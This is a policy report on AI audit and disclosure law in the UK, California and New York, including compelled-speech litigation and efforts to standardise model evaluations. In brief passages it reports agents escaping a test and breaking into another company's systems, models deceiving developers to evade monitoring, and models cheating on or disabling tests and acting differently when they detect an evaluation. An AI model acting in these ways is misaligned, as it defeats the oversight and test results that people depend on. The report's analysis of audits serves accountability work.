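The UK government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. In June 2026 it announced a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, whose members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group. In its first year the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on access to information. It will also recommend how to make British professional standards compatible with those abroad, but none of these measures obliges a company to hire an auditor.

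Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that on 20 July the prime minister broke up the department behind the roadmap, divided its work among other departments and appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first AI minister of cabinet rank. Narayan had announced the consortium, so the plan has some continuity.

On 30 November Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, including that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The wording leaves open whether developers must submit to a check, who counts as independent, what the experts may see and whether they publish their findings. The AI Security Institute, the government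 body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before a domestic law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Starting with an international agreement would help developers of the most advanced models, who sell worldwide and would otherwise face different checks in each country. But it also makes British rules depend on negotiations that other governments can delay.

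### The three regimes compared

| | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo a check? | Organisations handling personal information; services that can influence public opinion | Companies offering high-impact or very large AI systems, which check themselves | Nobody under a general AI law |
| Against what? | Privacy law; rules on content and security | The act and ministry guidelines | Whatever client and auditor agree, plus any sector rules |
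| Who checks? | The company or an outside agency; officials review security assessments | The company; outside certification is optional | A firm the client chooses |
| With what access? | In an audit ordered by regulators, the support the agency needs | No general right for outsiders | Set by contract |
| Who sees the result? | Regulators see ordered audits and filings; the public sees a list of algorithms | The ministry sees results for very large systems; users learn that a product uses AI | The client, unless it publishes |
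| What follows a bad result? | Compulsory repairs, and penalties if the company broke the law | Orders and small fines, mostly deferred in 2026 | Nothing automatic |

None of these regimes automatically accepts an audit from another. South Korea comes closest. Under Article 34 of its act, a company counts as having complied if it has taken measures equivalent to the Korean ones, as defined by decree, but the article does not recognise a foreign auditor's opinion of those measures. Documents prepared for the EU's AI Act could still save work in South Korea, and the ministry plans to adapt its guideline on impact assessments once the EU issues a template.

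Foreign buyers and regulators could more easily accept certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. UKAS is developing accreditation for the bodies that issue them. A Korean buyer or ministry could reasonably take such a certificate as evidence that a British company has working procedures for managing risk, but would learn little from it about whether a particular hiring tool is biased.

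Chinese audit results are the hardest to use elsewhere. They concern compliance with Chinese law, and the agency is not allowed to pass confidential business information to others, so a foreign regulator would have to get the report from the company. Auditors also check whether a company had official approval before giving personal information stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement. A regulator in London or Seoul might be able to read an audit's conclusion but not inspect the records behind it.

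Raw test results are the easiest to share between countries. If a laboratory records the model version, the questions and the scoring method, officials in another country can repeat the test and apply their own pass mark. They can't do the same with a finding that a company's pricing is "fair" under Chinese privacy law, or that it has protected "users" as Korean law defines them.

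## American frontier AI laws that require disclosure without an audit, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York wrote three bills that would have made developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models hire an outside auditor every year. California's governor vetoed one, and legislators removed the audit requirement from the other two before they became law. Those two laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and let the state fine them for breaking their own published rules or misleading the public.

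### SB 1047 and its audit clause

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

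The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have had a third-party auditor check each developer's compliance with its requirements every year from 1 January 2026, with access to unredacted documents. The auditor would have signed a report assessing the developer's compliance and internal controls and listing any breaches. The developer would have published a redacted version, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

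An auditor can easily tell whether a company has written a protocol, but the bill also asked for an opinion on whether the company took "reasonable care" and whether its model posed an "unreasonable" risk, which are much harder to judge. The bill made compliance with the protocol easier to check by requiring the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it.

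The bill also required California's Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But the rules weren't due until 1 January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. Until then, auditors would have to follow "best practices for auditors", which nobody had settled for AI. According to *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee had proposed starting the audits in 2028, which would have been after the final bill's deadline for the rules.

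A bad audit did not automatically lead to a fine. The attorney general could sue over any violation, but the large fines applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, these fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations, 30%.

### What the veto was about

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

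Newsom did not mention the audit clause in his veto message. His warning about a "false sense of security" concerned the smaller models that the bill left out, not the reliability of auditors. He did write that ways of addressing catastrophic risk are "rapidly evolving", which is a reason to doubt that auditors would know what to do, but he did not draw that conclusion. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that penalties must be enforceable. The veto is therefore poor evidence either that he opposed audits or that he would have accepted them in a narrower bill.

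### SB 53 gains an audit and loses it

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended, among other things, outside assessment of frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to enact the group's advice. On 16 July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed adding a yearly third-party audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the audits would start in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, a much narrower task than under SB 1047.

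The clause lasted less than two months. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the audit first among the provisions cut or weakened "to address opposition concerns". The committee doesn't say which opponent wanted each change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended.

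The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The committee's staff noted that this would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected.

The final law also requires less disclosure about outside testing than the July text did. The July text required a developer to disclose how much time and access outside assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or their freedom to speak about it. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A reader may learn that an outside group tested a model but not, for example, that the group had two days and needed permission to publish.

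Anthropic supported the bill and wrote to legislators that the bill put the expert group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. After the September amendments, the bill provided for little verification.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains models using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

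Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses third parties to assess risk. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

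The company publishes a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outsiders played. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, doesn't qualify on that ground if nobody is hurt. The incident could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed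 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) shows that the fines also apply when a company fails to follow its own framework.

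### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with an audit clause copied almost word for word from SB 1047. The first print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required the same yearly audit and signed report. But it had no counterpart to California's agency and board, so nobody would have written rules for the auditors. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, had listed four things AI companies needed to do, including to "have a third-party review the safety plan", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

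| Version | Date | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| S6953, first print | 27 March 2025 | Yes |
| S6953-A, amended print | Spring 2025 | Yes |
| S6953-B and A6453-B, passed by both houses | June 2025 | Almost certainly gone |
| Act as signed and then amended | December 2025 and March 2026 | No |

Accounts differ on when New York dropped the audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) states that the state "initially passed" the requirement, which was then "quietly stripped" during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The wording of the bills suggests that it was removed earlier. The first print let developers redact "a safety and security protocol or audit report" before publishing it. The matching definition in a later text of the same bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, mentions only the protocol,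 and that text also lacks the section protecting employees. The changes negotiated with the governor came in a separate bill, S8828, so a text numbered A6453 shows what legislators themselves had agreed. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, written soon after the vote, describes the bill as requiring safety documents and incident reports.

The audit clause was therefore probably removed between the New York State Senate's amended print, which still included it, and the vote in June 2025. If so, it was not removed in Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiations. NYU Stern blames industry in general without naming a company, and the prints do not show who asked for the change.

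Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the bill amending it on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the amendments brought the law closer to California's, reduced the number of developers it covers, lowered the fines and postponed enforcement to 1 January 2027. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the amended version of the bill printed in 2025.

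New York's law remains somewhat stricter than California's. According to the bill's sponsor, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must describe their practices "in detail", including their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and can issue rules.

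### How disclosure is supposed to make enforcement possible

These laws let a state enforce safety commitments without deciding what a safe model is. Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company releases a model after only one team has tested it. The attorney general only has to show that the company didn't do what it promised, not that the model was dangerous or that two teams are better than one. If the company also announced that it had followed its framework, it may have made a false statement as well.

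The approach avoids the hardest problem in SB 1047, judging whether a developer took reasonable care. It also makes it harder for companies to abandon their promises. Anthropic argued in its letter that without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Even if the disclosure duties survive free speech challenges, the state still has to find out what the company did.

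Outsiders can see that a company has published no framework, or that its report on a new model leaves out a test that its framework promised. But if the report states that two teams tested the model, readers can't confirm it, because the test records, internal messages and unredacted documents stay with the company. California's law doesn't order any state body to inspect these records regularly, so breaches come to light mainly when an employee reports them or an incident is serious enough to expose them. An auditor would fill this gap, and even a modest audit against the company's own framework would fill much of it.

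Disclosure without a minimum standard also gives companies a reason to be vague. NYU Stern gives the example of a framework in which a company writes that "we may also solicit external expert input". No investigator could prove a breach of that sentence, whereas a company that promises two teams and a fixed number of days takes on legal risk. SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act were meant to prevent this by requiring protocols that a third party could check. SB 53 has no such requirement, so New York's demand for detail may matter more than its larger fines.

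### The enforcement record

New York will have no enforcement record before 2027, when its law starts to apply. California's law has applied since January 2026. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish summaries of complaints from employees. Both will be anonymous and aggregated, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them. Neither has to cover whether companies followed their frameworks.

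A lack of lawsuits would not settle that question either, because an outsider who sees no violation can't tell whether the company complied or nobody checked. New York City's hiring law has the same problem.

### New York's bills for outside verification

New York legislators have since tried to restore the requirement for an outside audit. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on 15 May 2026, shortly before Illinois adopted an audit requirement. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, has the same text.

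Every large frontier developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" each year. The verifier would report whether the developer had complied with its framework, where the framework was too unclear to check, and whether the developer's redactions were lawful. It would also compare its own findings with what the developer had told the public and officials. The verifier would see the developer's records and point out empty promises, which fairly directly addresses the two main weaknesses of disclosure.

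The verifier would get unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. The new state office and the attorney general could read the full report, but the public could not obtain it under the state's freedom of information law. A developer that failed to comply would face the RAISE Act's existing fines.

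The state office would write the procedure. By 1 July 2028 it would have to adopt rules on how it accredits verifiers, when it can withdraw accreditation, how much access developers must give, and what reports and summaries must contain. From 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work. The office would review the rules every year.

As in SB 1047, the checks would begin before the rules existed. If the bills passed in time for the RAISE Act's start in January 2027, companies could choose their own verifiers for almost two years, as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other. The bills do not require the office to decide how much testing is enough or how sure a verifier must be. The office could set such requirements under its general power to protect the "quality" of verification, or it could accredit competent people and let them choose the method.

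The Senate bill went to the Committee on Internet and Technology, and the Assembly bill to the Committee on Science and Technology. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

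## Legal and practical limits on compelled disclosure, 2024 to 2026

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so AI companies can challenge, as compelled speech, laws that make them publish safety frameworks or audit reports. States may still compel many disclosures, but how much they have to prove in court depends on the kind of statement they demand.

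### Three tests for compelled speech

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. It covers commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that most disclosure laws judged by this test survive it.

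Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to other commercial speech, which means the law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. If the state dictates the content of noncommercial speech, courts apply strict scrutiny. The state then needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

Much therefore depends on how courts interpret "commercial" and "uncontroversial". The core example of commercial speech is an offer to sell something, and a risk assessment does not offer anything for sale. The "uncontroversial" requirement has become harder to satisfy since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that mentioned abortion. Courts later struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could use the same argument against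 a compulsory statement that its model might help someone build a biological weapon.

### The Ninth Circuit's rulings on risk reports and content policies

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered a California law on children's privacy. The law required online businesses to write a report on each product that children were likely to use. The report had to address whether the product could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and the business had to plan how to reduce the risks.

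In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the court kept California's reporting requirement blocked. It applied strict scrutiny because each business had to form an opinion about which content harms children and then act as a censor. California's lawyers pointed out that the reports were confidential and went only to the attorney general, but Judge Smith answered that the First Amendment can apply even when a company speaks only to the government.

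The ruling leaves room for some risk assessments. Smith wrote that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem", and contrasted the children's reports with a privacy rule that makes large companies count requests to delete personal data. The exact limit matters beyond children's websites. National Law Review's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US?* counts 18 state privacy laws that require assessments of high-risk data processing.

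Less than three weeks later, the same judges blocked the part of a California social media law that required companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other disputed categories. California called this a transparency measure. Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, asked in reply, "transparency into what?" The court held that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its opinions on disputed political subjects are not, even if it has already written them into its policies. Smith added that if speech became commercial whenever it might influence customers, a state could make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations.

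### Climate reports and training data

The ruling most useful for thinking about AI audits came on 9 November 2026, when a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. The panel let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

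The panel found two other duties likely unconstitutional. One was to report emissions from suppliers, customers and others outside the company's control. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect this data from others or estimate it, and the court thought neither method accurate enough. The other was to publish a report on climate-related financial risk, which required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy.

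The first case about an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued over the law and has also challenged Colorado's AI law. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the attorney general's response that AB 2013 covers "classic commercial speech".

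Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. He agreed that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, because he saw the case as far removed from misleading advertisements. He thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

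The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could also nullify other disclosure laws.

| What the company must disclose | Test | Result so far |
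|---|---|---|
| Risk that a product exposes children to harmful content | Strict | Blocked |
| How a platform defines hate speech, misinformation and similar categories | Strict | Blocked |
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate | In force |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | Strict | Blocked |
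| Summary of AI training data | Intermediate, in the lower court | In force, appeal pending |

All of these rulings are preliminary, so the judges decided only who was likely to win. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that either side in the climate case may ask the full court to rehear it.

### How the cases might apply to AI audits

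No court has yet ruled on a compulsory AI audit, so these cases apply to one only by analogy. Ninth Circuit rulings also don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

A published audit report is easiest to defend if it records what happened: which model the auditor tested, with what access, what the tests found, and whether the company kept the commitments in its framework. These are facts about the company's own operations, like its emissions or the impact ratios that New York City requires. An estimate of how likely a model is to cause mass casualties looks more like the climate risk reports, because it predicts events that depend on other people. The state could reply that the estimate concerns the company's own product and that customers would want it. That argument is fair for a test score but weaker for a probability on which experts disagree widely.

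California's SB 53 requires both kinds of statement, in the framework and in the summaries of risk assessments. The company writes both in its own words, which helps the state defend the law, but the businesses in the *NetChoice* case could also choose their words and objected to having to give an opinion at all. A duty to report how customers use a model inside their own products would raise a different problem, because the customers hold the data.

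Sending an audit report only to a regulator reduces the burden on the company but doesn't avoid First Amendment scrutiny. Smith observed that confidentiality might count as narrow tailoring, yet a confidential report does little to inform the public, which can undermine the state's justification for requiring it. A state would do better to justify confidential audits as a way of enforcing its safety rules. It could also order companies to admit an auditor and hand over existing records, which looks more like regulating conduct, with any speech incidental to it, than like dictating a statement.

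An auditor's opinion is the speech of an auditor who has agreed to give it for a fee, but the company could still object to posting a critic's views on its own website. New York's pending bills weaken this objection by having the verifier publish the summary. It also matters whether the opinion is a factual finding, such as "The company ran four of the five tests it promised", or a judgment, such as "The company took reasonable care", which is the kind of opinion SB 1047 asked for. Securities law has long required opinions from accountants, but those concern past accounts and help investors decide whether to buy shares. An opinion on catastrophic risk is less closely connected to any sale.

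Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to a product. The advice is sensible, but most readers learn less from a list of completed tests than from an expert's view of whether the results are alarming. Legislators should also make sure that each part of an audit law can stay in force if a court strikes down another. The appeals court sent the climate case back to the lower court to decide whether the emissions law can stay in force without its supplier and customer rules. If it can't, the state may lose the reports that the appeals court allowed.

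### Trade secrets, security and privilege

Information that loses its secrecy usually loses its protection as a trade secret, so companies have a reason to resist publication. xAI argued that AB 2013 took its property by exposing such secrets. The advocacy group CAIDP objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI's claim failed at the preliminary stage because its allegations were too general. A company that wants to cut passages from an audit report to protect a trade secret should expect to have to identify the secret. An auditor bound to confidentiality can usually examine the same material without destroying its protection.

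Publishing security details can endanger the public as well as the company. If a report explains how testers got past a model's safeguards, readers can repeat the attack until the developer fixes the fault. That risk justifies delaying publication of the method or removing it from the report, but seldom justifies hiding that the safeguards failed. Illinois's audit law has its own redaction rules, and evaluators' contracts may restrict publication further.

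A report given to the state can also become public, because journalists and competitors can request government records. This gives companies a reason to put as little as possible in writing. An exemption from these requests, like the one in New York's bills, removes that reason but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials acted on a bad report.

Legal privilege can also limit access to internal audits. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice, so a company may have its lawyers commission an audit and then claim privilege to withhold the analysis from regulators and litigants. The privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, so test logs remain available even when the lawyers' assessment is withheld. Showing a privileged document to an outside auditor can waive the protection, which gives companies a reason to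 withhold it. California's children's privacy law addressed this by letting risk reports keep their privileged status after the attorney general received them. An AI audit law could include a similar clause.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

Even a lawful disclosure may achieve little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws on training data: the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

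The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. This may help someone who wants to avoid all models trained on personal data, but people can't learn from it whether a developer used their own data. They would need a way to query the dataset, which no current policy requires. A law can also require the wrong information. For example, a representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model, and a developer can correct for an unrepresentative dataset during training.

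The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues found that food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model, have been poorly enforced. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random sampling and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

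AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce because it names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format. The likely penalty, under California's general unfair competition law, is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest summary could help copyright owners sue the developer for much more. Breaking the disclosure law might therefore cost a developer less than obeying it.

The impact gap appears when accurate information reaches people but doesn't improve companies' behaviour. American home loans come with about 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and have not stopped predatory lending. Customers may also have no better alternative if every good model uses the same kinds of data. Companies can also respond to disclosure rules in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting was less risky for companies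 than leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources in no useful order.

These examples show how disclosure can fail, but most come from other industries, and the paper appeared in the month AB 2013 took effect. In the climate case, by contrast, WilmerHale reports that the court credited studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought. Emissions are easier to compare than AI risks because a tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing in every report. An audit could narrow the enforcement gap by checking whether disclosures are true, but it wouldn't help if the law required the wrong information.

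### Who should see an audit report

The strongest reason to publish audit reports in full is that outsiders can check the auditors. Researchers discovered the impossible ratios in New York's bias audits only because employers had posted the audits. Job seekers got little from the same documents, which supports the recommendation by Shen and colleagues that disclosures should serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* adds that the companies building AI shouldn't decide what the public may know about it. The institute's support for AB 2013 carries some weight because its work is defending free speech.

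Confidential filing makes it safer for companies to be candid. An auditor can describe an unrepaired weakness in detail, and the company has less reason to negotiate over the report's wording. But the public must then trust the regulator to read the report well. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found at the same companies. If the audits had been confidential, the agency might have been the only one to review them.

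A tiered system gives the regulator the full report and the public a shorter version. The EU's Digital Services Act works roughly this way, and New York's bills would too. This suits advanced AI better than publishing everything or nothing, provided that the company doesn't control the public version. At a minimum, the public should learn what the auditor examined, what access they had, what they concluded and which questions they couldn't answer. Few of these facts would help an attacker, and most are the kind of factual statement that courts have been most willing to let states compel. Sensitive findings could stay confidential for a fixed period and be published only if the company hasn't fixed the fault by then, as happens with the PCAOB's criticisms of audit firms' quality controls.

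## Attempts to agree on an audit procedure, 2022 to 2026

Two auditors can measure the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because the conclusion depends partly on choices each auditor makes during testing. Suppose a law forbids companies from releasing a model that can break into a well-defended network more than 50% of the time, and a model succeeds in 12% of single attempts. One auditor reports 12% and clears the model. Another gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as done if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, so the second auditor reports 72% and the model fails the audit.

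| How the auditor scores the task | Result for the same model |
|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 12% |
| At least two successes in three attempts | 4% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 47% |
| At least one success in six attempts | 54% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 72% |

The most relevant score depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry easily and recognise success benefits from all ten attempts, so 72% is closer to the real danger. If the first failure sets off an alarm, 12% is closer. A legal limit of 50% is therefore of little use unless it specifies the number of attempts.

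The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard. If a model always solves 12 of a test's 100 tasks and never solves the other 88, ten attempts at each task would still give a score of 12%. A reader who sees only the average can't tell how the model's success rate varies across tasks, and so can't convert one auditor's score into another's.

Chance also affects the result. An auditor limited to 25 attempts would expect three successes from this model. But at the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in 25 are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 31%.

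Assessors can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a limit even when they share much of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from AI that automates AI research, using a private version and other unpublished data, which Anthropic provided. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law attached duties to that threshold, whether Anthropic had broken the law could depend on whose assessment was used.

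### What government testers have agreed

Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran its first joint test, on a model from Meta. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders and human reviewers differed in how reliably they judged the answers. The choice of grader could therefore change a result even when the model and questions were the same. In a third exercise, on AI agents, members focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the models' scores.

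The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of attempts affects results, and that averaging the attempts, taking the majority result and requiring at least one success measure different things. It asks evaluators to choose the method that suits their purpose and document the choice. Both auditors of the 12% model could have followed this guidance.

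The guidance lists several other reasons why two evaluators might get different results:

- **The host.** Companies that run the same model on their own servers may compress it or limit how much text it can read, which can change its abilities.
- **The prompt.** Identical prompts make models easier to compare, but a prompt that doesn't suit a model can hide what it is able to do.
- **Cheating.** A model may find the answers online or disable a test it is failing. An evaluator who leaves internet access on could mistake copying for skill.
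- **Signs of a test.** A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated.

NAAIMES is firmer about keeping the questions used to improve the prompts separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may work only on the questions used to tune them. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the score. On a test of 100 questions, this leaves at most 30 for the score, few enough for chance to noticeably affect it. NAAIMES relaxes the split for very large tests.

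The guidance covers only tests that software grades, and it leaves out how to interpret the results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. An auditor working under a law on catastrophic risk would need most of these. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's July meeting in Seoul.

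The members agree more readily on what evaluators should report. After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded agreement that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report the uncertainty in their results. The network's members and industry representatives couldn't agree on how flexible a report template should be. They also left open what evaluators should keep secret and how to test a whole system instead of just the model.

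Individual institutes have since proposed answers. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether there is anything to investigate further. The French advice is sensible for research, but an auditor who stops after a light test may miss a rare failure that a longer test would have found.

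### How much auditors differ

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) made the first broad survey of the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found that audits were poorly defined and lacked widely used standards, which made it hard to verify a company's claim that its product had been audited. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of the main findings, and a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly including accreditation. Many respondents worked in auditing and stood to gain from a mandate, so their support for a mandate is weaker evidence than their reports of unclear definitions and missing standards.

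Ojewale and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed hundreds of software tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They found many tools for setting standards and measuring how systems perform, but far less help with discovering harms or holding companies to account. Auditors can therefore measure a system in many ways, and their results may depend on which tools they choose. A shortage of measurement tools is not the main obstacle to an agreed procedure.

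*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 review, measured the variety in system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Three reviewers narrowed 4,259 documents to 58, in which they counted 33 qualities that auditors were supposed to assess, such as robustness, fairness and trust. The average document named seven, and one named 18.

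Only 45% of the documents used the word "auditor", and they differed on whether an auditor could work for the company under audit. About a third produced a fixed category, such as pass or fail, while 53% produced measurements. Some documents also treated a model's accuracy as evidence about the whole system. For instance, one study that claimed to audit skin cancer detection systems measured only the models.

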